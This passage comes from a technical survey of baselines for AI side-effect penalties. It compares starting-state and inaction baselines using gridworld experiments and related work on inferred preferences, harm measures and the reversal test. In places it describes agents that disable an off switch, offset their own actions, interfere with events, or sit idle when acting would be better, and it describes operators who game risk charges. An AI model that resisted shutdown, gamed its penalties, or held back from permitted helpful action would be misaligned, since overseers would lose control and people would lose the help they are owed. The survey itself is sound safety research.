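
The contract fixes the default for each action in advance, and the operator can't change it after seeing the charge. Otherwise the operator could replace the draft with a worse default, such as paying every invoice on arrival without checks. If that default carried a 2% chance of losing the $1,000, its risk would be about $34. The difference would be negative and the charge would fall to 0, even though the agent would be making the same payment with the same chance of fraud.

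A system can use these charges to decide whether to allow an action. The agent starts with a budget, and the system subtracts a cautious estimate of the charge for each action it allows. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, carries out the safe default, or asks a person. The default is therefore both the baseline and a fallback the agent can use, unlike a world in which nobody deployed the agent.

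Fixing the default doesn't stop an operator from lowering the charge in other ways, such as splitting one large refund into ten small ones. Chen prevents this by basing the charge on the running total within a defined boundary, such as one company's refunds over a set period, so that ten refunds of $50 incur the same charge as one of $500. The operator could still route some refunds through another company or an agent outside the boundary, so the contract needs further rules against that.

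The contract also can't guarantee that the default is safe. A trader may want to sell a falling share, but the paper trade leaves the trader holding it. If the risk of holding the share is $500 and the risk of selling it carefully is $100, the agent could sell it so carelessly that the risk rises to $400 and still incur no penalty. As in the spilled coffee example, the default is so bad that it hides the damage the agent does.

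## How the baselines compare in experiments

Researchers have compared these baselines mainly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The main studies are early ones, from 2018 to 2020.

### Three baselines on the same tasks

In their 2018 paper, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran relative reachability and attainable utility in truncated and absolute versions. They ran unreachability and relative reachability both with discounting (γ_r = 0.99) and without it, but ran attainable utility only with discounting because learning had trouble converging without it. This gave eight penalties for each baseline. The penalties for the stepwise baseline included inaction rollouts.

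The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each state-action pair. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, acting less and less randomly over the first 9,000 and not at all randomly in the last 1,000. It also learned reachability during training. At first it treated every state as unreachable from every other, and each move could reveal a new or shorter route.

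Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents with a performance function that the agents never observed. It represents what the designer really wants, such as reaching the goal without taking the sushi. They scaled it so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the task is designed to detect. For each penalty and task, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, kept the one with the highest score over the last 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

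| Task | Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Belt vase | Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Belt vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Belt vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted and truncated | Pass | Pass | Pass |
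| Belt vase | Relative reachability, other versions | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Belt vase | Attainable utility, truncated | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Belt vase | Attainable utility, absolute | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Box | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off switch | Unreachability, and absolute versions of the others | Pass | Pass | Not run |
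| Off switch | Truncated versions of the others | Pass | Fail | Not run |

In the sushi task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Unreachability avoided a score of 0 only because its penalty is always 1 in this task. With either inaction baseline, all the penalties scored close to 1.

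An agent with no penalty also did well in the belt vase task, scoring 0.98. With initial inaction, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 because of offsetting. Truncated attainable utility had mixed results because those agents sometimes left the vase safe.

The box task comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of test environments. A box blocks the way to the goal, and each move lowers the reward by 1. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can later push it back. Without a penalty, the agent took the short path and scored 0. The unreachability penalty did no better with any baseline. After pushing the box back, the agent is on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original arrangement and gets the maximum penalty for either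 path. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalize the corner path more, because a box stuck in the corner rules out every state with the box elsewhere.

In the off-switch task, an agent passes if it leaves the switch alone. With the initial inaction baseline, only the truncated penalties failed. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline because their rollout method assumes a world without chance events, and this task has them. They also note that the pattern doesn't hold in another off-switch task, from AI Safety Gridworlds, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

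Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did best across the sushi, belt vase and box tasks, along with undiscounted truncated relative reachability with initial inaction. The evidence for choosing between baselines comes almost entirely from the sushi and belt vase tasks, because nothing in the box task moves unless the agent moves it, which makes the starting state and the initial inaction outcome the same. Agents without a penalty already did well on the sushi and belt vase tasks, so these mostly measure whether a penalty makes behaviour worse, and only the box task measures whether a penalty prevents damage.

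Because β was chosen by the hidden score, the failures are more informative than the successes. A score of 0 means that none of the eight weights produced good behaviour. But in these two tasks, taking the sushi requires no extra steps and moving the vase loses no reward, so even the smallest weight is enough to cause bad behaviour. In the simplified belt example from earlier, offsetting reduced the agent's penalty by about 1.4β over 15 steps. If each move lost 1 point of reward, as in the box task, and putting the vase back took three moves, offsetting would increase the agent's total reward only when β was above about 2. The zeros therefore show that the incentive exists, but not how strong it would be in a task where interference or offsetting reduced the reward.

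### Changing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, which starts from a complete method and changes one part at a time. Their complete method uses the stepwise inaction baseline, an absolute penalty and rollouts. They tested it in five gridworlds:

- **Crate:** this is the box task under another name.
- **Person:** someone paces back and forth in the agent's way, and the agent should not bump into them.
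- **Off switch:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch.
- **Vase:** the agent rescues a vase from a belt and should not put it back.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earns 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score deducts 2 if it causes the side effect. In the off-switch task, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so it does best by leaving the task unfinished.

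The agents learned how to pursue 30 random auxiliary goals over 6,000 episodes, of which the first 4,000 were purely random exploration. Most of them then used a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead, with the penalty weight λ fixed at 0.67. The results were as follows:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
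| Without a model or rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Truncated penalty | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction, truncated | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The starting-state agent went out of its way to stop the pallet, and the initial inaction agent put the vase back on the belt, the same two faults that Krakovna and colleagues found. In the off-switch column, the stepwise agent passes only with rollouts and an absolute penalty, so the stepwise baseline isn't enough by itself. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts included the relevant events.

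The relative reachability agent differs from the complete method in its baseline, truncated penalty, auxiliary goals and λ of 0.2, so its results alone don't show what caused its two failures. In the rows above it, changing only the baseline to initial inaction causes the failure with the vase, and changing only the penalty to a truncated one causes the failure with the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks with a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty, but they did not test this. Krakovna and colleagues tested that combination on the sushi, belt vase and box tasks, and it passed all three.

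In the off-switch task with the starting-state baseline, Krakovna's agents left the switch alone and Turner's disabled it, even though both studies used the same environment. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner's agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never finishes any task that ends at a goal. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each task, up to 300, so they could use a value that protected the switch without applying it to other tasks. A real-world agent would need one weight for everything it does.

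### Future tasks with and without a baseline

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward with no baseline and with the initial inaction baseline. They also tested a reversibility reward, which the agent gets for being able to return to the starting state. This reward is close to the starting-state baseline with plain unreachability.

In the changed sushi task, taking the dish requires a longer route. The added tasks are one with a vase on the shortest path, the box task, and two Soko-coin puzzles based on the box-pushing game Sokoban. In Soko-coin, the agent must collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. Coins disappear once collected, so the agent can't complete the task without doing something irreversible. The side effect is pushing a box against a wall, where the agent can't get it out again.

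They also chose the weight differently. Instead of using a hidden score, they tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one that still let the agent earn its full task reward. A designer could do this without having to write down every side effect. The table gives the average number of times per episode that agents took the sushi or caused a side effect, over the last 1,000 episodes:

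| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, initial inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, initial inaction, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

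The baseline affects results only in the sushi task, the only environment here that changes on its own. Without a baseline, the agent took the longer route to save the dish in every episode. It still earned its full reward because the grid search had selected the largest weight that allowed full reward. With a smaller weight, the agent might not have taken the detour, so choosing the weight this way can make interference more likely as well as prevent more damage.

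The reversibility reward kept the agent from breaking the vase, because the agent could go round it and still return to the start. It made no difference in the box and coin tasks, where every route to the goal makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses the whole reward whichever route it takes.

The neural network estimates how easily the agent could reach a goal, so the program doesn't have to store a value for every pair of states. With the network, the baseline cut the number of times the agent took the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The network also made mistakes unrelated to the baseline, and in the three-coin puzzle the agent still trapped about one box in three. The exact method ran out of memory on that puzzle.

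These experiments don't compare initial and stepwise inaction. The 2020 paper's recommendation of initial inaction is based on the door example, which Krakovna and colleagues analyzed without training agents on it.

### Larger worlds and language models

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the attainable utility penalty to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Its worlds have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, and small disturbances can spread over time.

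The penalty compares each action with a no-op at the same step, using a single auxiliary goal. Random goals would have been too hard to learn in such a large environment, so a neural network derived the goal from observations collected during random exploration. Agents with this penalty completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

The thesis trains the agent with one baseline and measures side effects against another. At the end of an episode, it compares the green cells with how they would have looked if the world had evolved naturally for the same number of steps, which amounts to an initial inaction baseline. An agent can therefore do well on this longer comparison even though its training penalty covers one action at a time. In SafeLife, an idle agent is also different from no agent, because cells next to the agent cannot appear or die. The agent can disturb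 a moving pattern just by standing beside it.

Some recent work adopts a baseline without testing alternatives. For example, Tong and colleagues chose stepwise inaction for their vat-smashing agents on theoretical grounds. Their ablations removed whole reward terms but kept the baseline the same.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* varied the default action for language-model agents working on software tasks. With each of four defaults, the rate of bad outcomes stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target. However, the method raises the penalty weight after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, so it is designed to reach the target with any safe default. The result shows that adjusting the weight can make up for differences between defaults, but agents might still behave differently under each one. The tasks were also separate from one another, so an agent had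 no earlier work to undo.

### What the gridworlds leave untested

The three gridworld studies agree on the main points but share several weaknesses. The most obvious is the hidden score in the 2018 paper. Calculating it requires already knowing that the sushi should be eaten and the vase saved, and a designer who knew this could put it straight into the reward. The scores are also for the best weight found, so we can't tell from them how many other weights would have worked. Turner and colleagues did vary λ for their model-free agent, which began to cause side effects in the crate task when λ was small.

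Much of the difficulty of using inaction baselines doesn't show up when the simulator is perfect. The 2018 paper and Turner's planning agents used simulators that gave exactly what would follow a no-op. The 2020 agents had to estimate this, but their worlds were small enough for them to try a no-op in most of the places that mattered. None of these gridworld experiments tested what happens when the model of inaction is wrong.

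Some deviation measures are also hard to compute in large worlds. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a world with 1,000 states and 10^18 for a world with a billion. Attainable utility needs only one set of estimates for each auxiliary goal, which made it easier to use in SafeLife.

The choice of tasks also favours the stepwise baseline. Researchers built the sushi task to expose interference and the belt vase to expose offsetting, which are faults of the other two baselines. The weaknesses of stepwise inaction appear when an agent must start something risky and then control it, as with the open door or the red light, and none of the gridworld tasks requires this. Doing nothing is also harmless in these worlds, since the agent just stays on its square. The tasks therefore can't show how a baseline that includes a car crash would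 hide damage. Naiff and Goel describe the formal versions of these baselines as illustrations and first steps, not as methods ready for real problems.

### The baselines side by side

The table below includes one property that doesn't follow from the experiments, which is that the starting-state baseline can cause offsetting. It never did in the belt task, because putting the vase back breaks it and takes the world further from the start. But where nothing changes by itself, the starting state and the initial inaction outcome are the same, so the two baselines give the same incentives. Suppose a robot earns a one-time reward for opening a window and then gets a penalty at every step while it is open. With either baseline, it has a reason to close the window again.

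| | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes, where the world changes by itself | Not with events that would have happened anyway, but possibly with people's reactions to the agent | No | No |
| Offsetting | Possible, though not in the belt task | Yes, unless the penalty is undiscounted and truncated | No | No |
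| Delayed effects | Penalized once they happen | Penalized once they happen, so the agent has a reason to prevent them | Missed if the agent could still have prevented them | Penalized when the agent acts, with no reason to prevent them afterwards |
| Depends on elapsed time | No | Yes | No | No |
| What the program simulates | Nothing | The world without the agent's actions, from deployment until now | One no-op from the previous state | One no-op, then what follows from both the real state and the baseline |

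## How each baseline favours the status quo

A penalty for lost options gives an agent a reason to protect some version of the status quo, and the baseline determines which one. With the starting-state baseline, the agent avoids penalties by keeping the world as it was at deployment. With the initial inaction baseline, it avoids them by keeping the world on the course it would have taken without the agent. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it avoids them by leaving alone whatever is now under way, including anything it started.

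### A rescue under each baseline

An invented example shows how much the baselines can differ. A robot works in an archive that holds 100 boxes of records, none of them copied. Being able to read a box counts as one option, and all 100 are open when the robot starts work. Then a pipe bursts. If the robot does nothing, the water will ruin 30 boxes. The robot can block the water with a heavy cabinet, which saves 20 of the 30 but crushes 5 boxes that would have stayed dry.

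The penalty is truncated, undiscounted relative reachability, computed over these 100 options instead of states. It equals the number of options lost relative to the baseline, divided by 100. To simplify the arithmetic, the robot receives the penalty once, after the water has drained.

| | Boxes left | Starting state | Inaction, truncated | Inaction, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks the water | 85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
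| Robot does nothing | 70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Measured against the starting state, which has 100 readable boxes, the robot loses 15 by acting and 30 by standing still. The inaction baseline has only 70. Against that baseline, a truncated penalty counts the 5 boxes the robot crushes but ignores the 20 it saves. An absolute penalty counts both, for a total of 25, which is five times the penalty for the damage alone.

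The two inaction baselines give the same figures because the robot did not cause the burst. Suppose instead that the robot burst the pipe by hitting it an hour ago. With the initial inaction baseline, the pipe is whole and all 100 boxes are readable, so the penalties are 0.15 for blocking the water and 0.30 for letting it run, the same as with the starting-state baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the water is already running when the robot makes its next choice, so the penalties are again 0.05 for blocking it and 0 for letting it run.

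In a world without chance events, an idle agent matches its inaction baseline, so its penalty is 0. Truncated and absolute measures can't go below 0, so no action can get a lower penalty than inaction, however much would be lost by doing nothing. If the water were going to ruin 99 of 100 boxes and the robot could save those 99 by crushing the other one, a truncated penalty would be 0.01 for the rescue and 0 for doing nothing.

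The reason to act therefore has to come from the task reward. With a penalty weight β of 1, the robot blocks the water if its reward for dry records is more than 0.05 under the truncated penalty, or more than 0.25 under the absolute one. With the starting-state baseline, it needs no such reward and would block the water even if doing so reduced its task reward by up to 0.15. But that baseline would give the robot just as much reason to save 20 of the 30 boxes if they were on their way to a shredder under a privacy rule, which would be interference.

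These baselines affect behaviour only because the deviation measure does not let gains cancel losses. If it subtracted gains from losses, the rescue would score (5 − 20)/100, or −0.15, against inaction, and the robot would have a reason to carry it out. Against the starting state, acting would also score 0.15 less than doing nothing. The two baselines would agree because neither depends on what the robot does, so each would add the same constant to every plan's score. The measure would then only reward having as many options as possible, which would bring back interference and give the robot a reason to gain power.

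A penalty that measures distance from the status quo can also fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. One tonne of a toxic by-product would then bring a smaller penalty than three tonnes of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because a high weight keeps the plant idle and a lower one still favours whichever reaction makes the least waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

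### Why every action looks costly in a chaotic world

Inaction baselines favour doing nothing even more strongly in chaotic environments. Suppose the 100 options are now outdoor plans in various places next month, and the weather gives each one an even chance of being possible. If the robot does nothing, about 50 will be possible. If it crosses the room, it stirs the air, and by next month the weather is different everywhere. About 50 plans will still be possible, but only about 25 of those would also have been possible if the robot had done nothing.

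The robot has lost 25 options and gained 25, so the truncated penalty is 0.25 and the absolute penalty is 0.50, although people are no worse off on average. Any other movement would receive about the same penalties, and only the no-op would receive none.

A robot with a poor weather model would give each plan a 50% chance whether or not it moved, so the penalty would be 0. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an agent predicts, the stronger its reason to stay still.

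Real damage then becomes hard to see among the other differences. Suppose the robot's task on the far side of the room is worth 1 and there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase adds 0.01 to the deviation, and going round it reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot will cross the room only if the penalty weight β is below 4, since otherwise the penalty of 0.25β for crossing is at least as large as the reward. It will go round the vase only if β is above 10, so no value of β makes it do both.

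Designers often start with a high weight and lower it in steps until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing straight to one at which it is unsafe. In the vase example, smaller steps wouldn't help, because there is no safe weight in between.

One suggested remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. A program that forecasts online sales, for example, doesn't need to model each customer. But Lindner and colleagues note that the environment is just as sensitive as before, and that some of the effects, such as changes in the weather, show up in coarse descriptions too. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, works better in the robot example. If the robot's program averages over disturbances that the robot doesn't cause, each outdoor plan has a 50% chance with or without the movement, and only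 the vase still counts.

The starting-state baseline doesn't push the robot towards inaction in this way. If all 100 plans were possible at the start, the robot would lose about 50 of them whether or not it moved. A robot that could forecast the weather very well would look for the movement that leads to the fewest cancelled plans, which is interference on a large scale.

### The present state as evidence of what people want

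Favouring the present makes sense if there is reason to think the present is good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) offers one. By the time a robot starts work in a home, the people living there have already arranged it to suit themselves. Action is more likely than inaction to spoil that arrangement, and Shah and colleagues think this is why the inaction baseline is appealing.

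*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no wear, people must have been avoiding it on purpose, and the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone walk around it.

Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that her reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights θ, a model of Alice gives the probability of each thing she might have done. The model assumes that she nearly always picks the best action when it matters a lot and acts almost at random when it doesn't. The program then adds up the probabilities of every past that ends in the state s_0, the one the robot finds on arrival, and looks for the weights that make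 this state most likely:

θ* = argmax_θ ln p(s_0 | θ)

An intact vase is evidence that someone has been careful with it. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day. The vase would then have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of surviving 30 days, whereas it would almost certainly survive with someone careful. An intact vase after 30 days is therefore about 24 times as likely if the person was careful.

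The robot adds these inferred preferences to the reward its designer wrote. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties in five small gridworlds. One penalizes any difference from the features of the starting state. The other is truncated, undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

| World | What the robot should do | Difference from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
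|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in a room | Go round the vase | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toy train | Go round the moving train | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apple trees | Pick apples, with no task reward | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train with batteries | Keep the train running, with no task reward for it | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Distant vase | Go round a vase that was never in Alice's way | Pass | Pass | Fail |

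In the toy train world, the agent with the first penalty broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is.

The argument for inaction fails in the battery example. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. There were two batteries when Alice began and one when the robot arrived. The train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that she wanted it to run, and the robot fetched the last battery. Agents with either penalty treated using the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

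The running train was part of the status quo, but it was running only because Alice had put a battery in it. Gardens, databases and other things that need upkeep also last only because people maintain them. That effort is evidence that people want these things to continue, and the agent has to act to keep them going. Shah and colleagues' own evidence therefore supports an agent that protects what people have built. Such an agent often, but not always, behaves like one with an inaction baseline.

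Their results also suggest that the present state is better evidence of what to leave alone than of what to do. When the program assumed Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still correctly inferred what the robot should avoid. But it did worse with the apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggested that she didn't want them very much.

The inference can miss preferences that a plain penalty would satisfy. In the last world, Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so when the program knew where she had started, it could infer nothing about her preferences from the vase's survival, and the robot broke it. When the program treated every starting place as equally likely, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot went round it. Shah and colleagues also give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but did not arrange. A program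 that looks for traces of human effort would miss this preference, whereas an agent that avoids changing the air would satisfy it without knowing about it.

Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to cause interference wherever the world changes by itself, because it uses the starting state. The toy train is some evidence against this. The algorithm put no weight on the train's position, which changed constantly and so did not help explain the starting state. However, none of the five worlds includes a person who uses something up while the robot works, as the customer does in the sushi restaurant.

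### Measuring harm against a world without the agent

People also keep improving things after the robot arrives. A definition by Marklund and colleagues can be used to measure the difference between the world as it was before the robot and the world as it would have become without it.

They treat anything worse than the world without the agent as harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful in this sense without being a catastrophe. To measure the degree of harm, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is how good a sequence of states would be, by human preferences, if it had nothing to do with those preferences. Formally, the sequence comes from whichever probability distribution the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic if

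V ≤ η·V^⊥ + (1 − η)·V^∅

V^∅ is the baseline value, V^⊥ is the orthogonal value, and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, an agent meets the condition only if it does as badly as the orthogonal value or worse. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with an AI that pursues an unrelated goal, which they expect to do less harm than a malicious one, so they don't use the worst possible outcome as their reference point.

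They work out both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges join up. The world is always on one square, and its reward depends on the distance d to two special squares, S⁺, which people want to be near, and S⁻, which they want to avoid:

r(s) = exp(−d(S⁺, s)²/2σ²) − exp(−d(S⁻, s)²/2σ²)

With σ = 5, the reward is about 1 at S⁺ and about 0.6 five squares away, if S⁻ is far away. S⁺ and S⁻ are each equally likely to be on any square. When the agent becomes available, the world is fairly close to S⁺ because people have been improving it. At each later step without the agent, the world has an 80% chance of moving one square closer to S⁺. The discount factor is 0.9.

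If the world stayed where it was when the agent became available, it would be worth about 4.1 on average. Further improvements by people would add about 3.7, for a baseline value of about 7.8. A sequence of states unrelated to human preferences is worth 0, since it is as likely to be near S⁻ as near S⁺.

An agent that kept the world exactly as it found it, the ideal outcome under a starting-state baseline, would achieve 4.1 and lose the other 3.7. This would put it almost halfway (3.7/7.8, or 0.47) from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. These figures are a reason to prefer an inaction baseline over the starting state, provided people really are improving things.

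The gridworld assumes that the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value and doesn't test it. Marklund and colleagues put the starting square near S⁺ and made the world drift towards it, and they describe the exact distributions as quite arbitrary. They expect the baseline value to be higher in realistic settings too, but they acknowledge contrived exceptions. For example, the world could start near S⁻, with people tending to make it worse. If that world exactly mirrored the gridworld, the baseline value would be about −7.8. An agent that wiped out everything people had made would then achieve 0 and count as an improvement. The definition is meaningful only when the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value.

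It is hard to imagine a whole civilisation getting worse by default if we judge it by its own preferences. But a household robot's effects are smaller and shorter-lived, and at that scale it is plausible that things are getting worse by default, as with the burst pipe, or a fire or infection that people haven't yet noticed.

Marklund and colleagues use an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. A human player has spent a long time building a city. Twelve symbols of Python are enough to describe a world of a billion cells in which every block is random. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe a city with parks and sophisticated buildings, so the city would be gone. Such a program also couldn't describe a city the player would hate, so the result would be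 far better than the worst case.

This definition measures value, so unlike an absolute penalty, it gives an agent credit for improving on the baseline. But an agent that lets the default outcome happen does no harm by this measure, no matter what it could have prevented.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

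Another study they describe shows that the reference point alone can change people's choices, much as a baseline changes a penalty. Researchers told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same options as 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose it. The first wording measures from the 600 expected deaths, as an inaction baseline would, while the second measures from everyone being alive, as a starting-state baseline would.

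When someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity, such as human intelligence, in one direction, Bostrom and Ord's remedy is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If the person thinks so, they have to explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. Few possible values are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. If the person can't give a reason, we can suspect status quo bias.

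An absolute penalty has this pattern. In the archive, an action that saves 20 boxes and destroys 5 gets a penalty of 0.25 relative to inaction, the same as an action that destroys 20 and saves 5. A truncated penalty does better, with penalties of 0.05 for the first and 0.20 for the second, but it still gives the first action no advantage over doing nothing.

The test puts the burden of explanation on whoever defends the status quo, and Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet it. One is to point to a process that would have moved the quantity to a good value. For example, evolution would have weeded out hearts that were too large or too small for the body. Shah and colleagues make the same kind of argument, with human effort in place of evolution.

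Bostrom and Ord also explain when the evolutionary argument fails, and most of these conditions carry over to homes and archives. Circumstances may have changed, as with a taste for sugar that was useful when food was scarce. The process may also have missed the better value or been unable to reach it. Records may be in a damp basement only because nobody had time to move them. The present state shows what people managed with the means they had, and a robot is usually there to give them more. This is a stronger objection to treating a missing improvement as evidence that nobody wants it than to treating an intact vase as evidence that someone wants it intact.

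Another defence is the cost of the change itself. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better but which might cost the United States too much to adopt. A third defence is that the possible losses from a change are larger than the possible gains. They stress that uncertainty alone isn't enough, since a change can also turn out better than expected.

The risk argument fits impact penalties best, because their purpose is to limit the damage from a reward that may be wrong. If an agent optimises a mistaken reward, a large change nobody asked for is more likely to do harm than good. But the argument applies to the changes the agent makes in pursuing that reward, so it gives no reason to penalise gains that people clearly want, such as the 20 dry boxes.

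Bostrom and Ord use a thought experiment in the same paper to test whether it should matter how a change comes about. A poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people use a safe gene therapy to raise their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone more intelligent than before the poisoning. They think it would be absurd to put poison back into the water to prevent this, and conclude that the same increase would also have been good if there had never been any poison.

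Suppose an agent has an inaction baseline and an absolute penalty. If the poison is disappearing by itself, the agent receives no penalty for letting people become more intelligent. If there was never any poison and the agent offers the therapy, it receives a penalty for the same result. On Vika's distinction between what happens by default and what should happen, the penalty measures what the agent changed, and the agent changed something only in the second case. The different penalties would be inconsistent only if they were judgements about which outcome is better. The reversal test is therefore an objection to reading a low penalty as a sign of a good outcome. It doesn't show that the agent should be free to make the change without asking anyone.

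### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Economists have another argument for caution, which doesn't depend on the present being good. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. If people will learn more about those benefits later, preserving the area now has an extra value, because they can still act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value, and it exists even if people don't dislike risk.

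Suppose developing a valley now brings 2 this year and 20 afterwards. If the valley is still wild next year, people will find out whether keeping it wild is worth 0 or 30, each equally likely, and can then either keep it wild or develop it and gain 20.

| Plan | This year | Later, if the wild valley is worth 0 | Later, if it is worth 30 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
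| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Developing now is the best plan if there is no chance to learn, but if there is, waiting is better by 3. The quasi-option value is 5, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it.

This argument holds only if preservation is the reversible choice. People can still develop the valley next year if they leave it alone now, but they can't get the wild valley back once they develop it. Doing nothing then keeps every option open, so the starting-state and inaction baselines both discourage development.

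Now suppose a fungus will kill the valley's forest this year unless someone sprays, and a dead forest is worth nothing except as land to develop. If nobody sprays, the average total is 20. If someone does, people can wait, learn and decide as before, and the average is 25 minus the cost of spraying. The quasi-option value is still 5, but now it is a reason to act. With the starting-state baseline, an agent would receive a penalty for letting the forest die. With an inaction baseline, the dead forest is the default, so the agent would receive no penalty for doing nothing, and an absolute penalty would discourage spraying.

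Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports keeping options open, and supports inaction only where inaction does that. Neither choice in the archive is reversible, because the water will ruin 30 boxes if the robot waits and the cabinet will crush 5 if the robot blocks the water. If people are equally likely to need any of the boxes later, the robot should block the water, since that leaves 15 more readable. But if the 5 boxes under the cabinet hold the town's land deeds and the 20 that blocking the water would save hold old telephone bills, the robot should leave the cabinet where it is.

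## When the world model used to record the baseline is replaced

The robot in the archive can count what it has lost because it describes the boxes in the same terms before and after the flood. A robot that works for years will probably replace its world model. Any baseline it recorded at the start will then be written in an ontology it no longer uses.

Smaller changes raise a milder form of the same problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong placed the interviewer's two examples, discoveries about how the world works and visits to slightly unfamiliar places, on a continuum with changes of ontology at one end.

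Replacing the world model affects the starting-state baseline most, because its record can be as old as the agent. With the initial inaction baseline, the program has been updating a reference state in the old model and has to transfer that state to the new one. The stepwise baseline needs only the last real state, so only one comparison involves both models.

### How de Blanc translates a utility function

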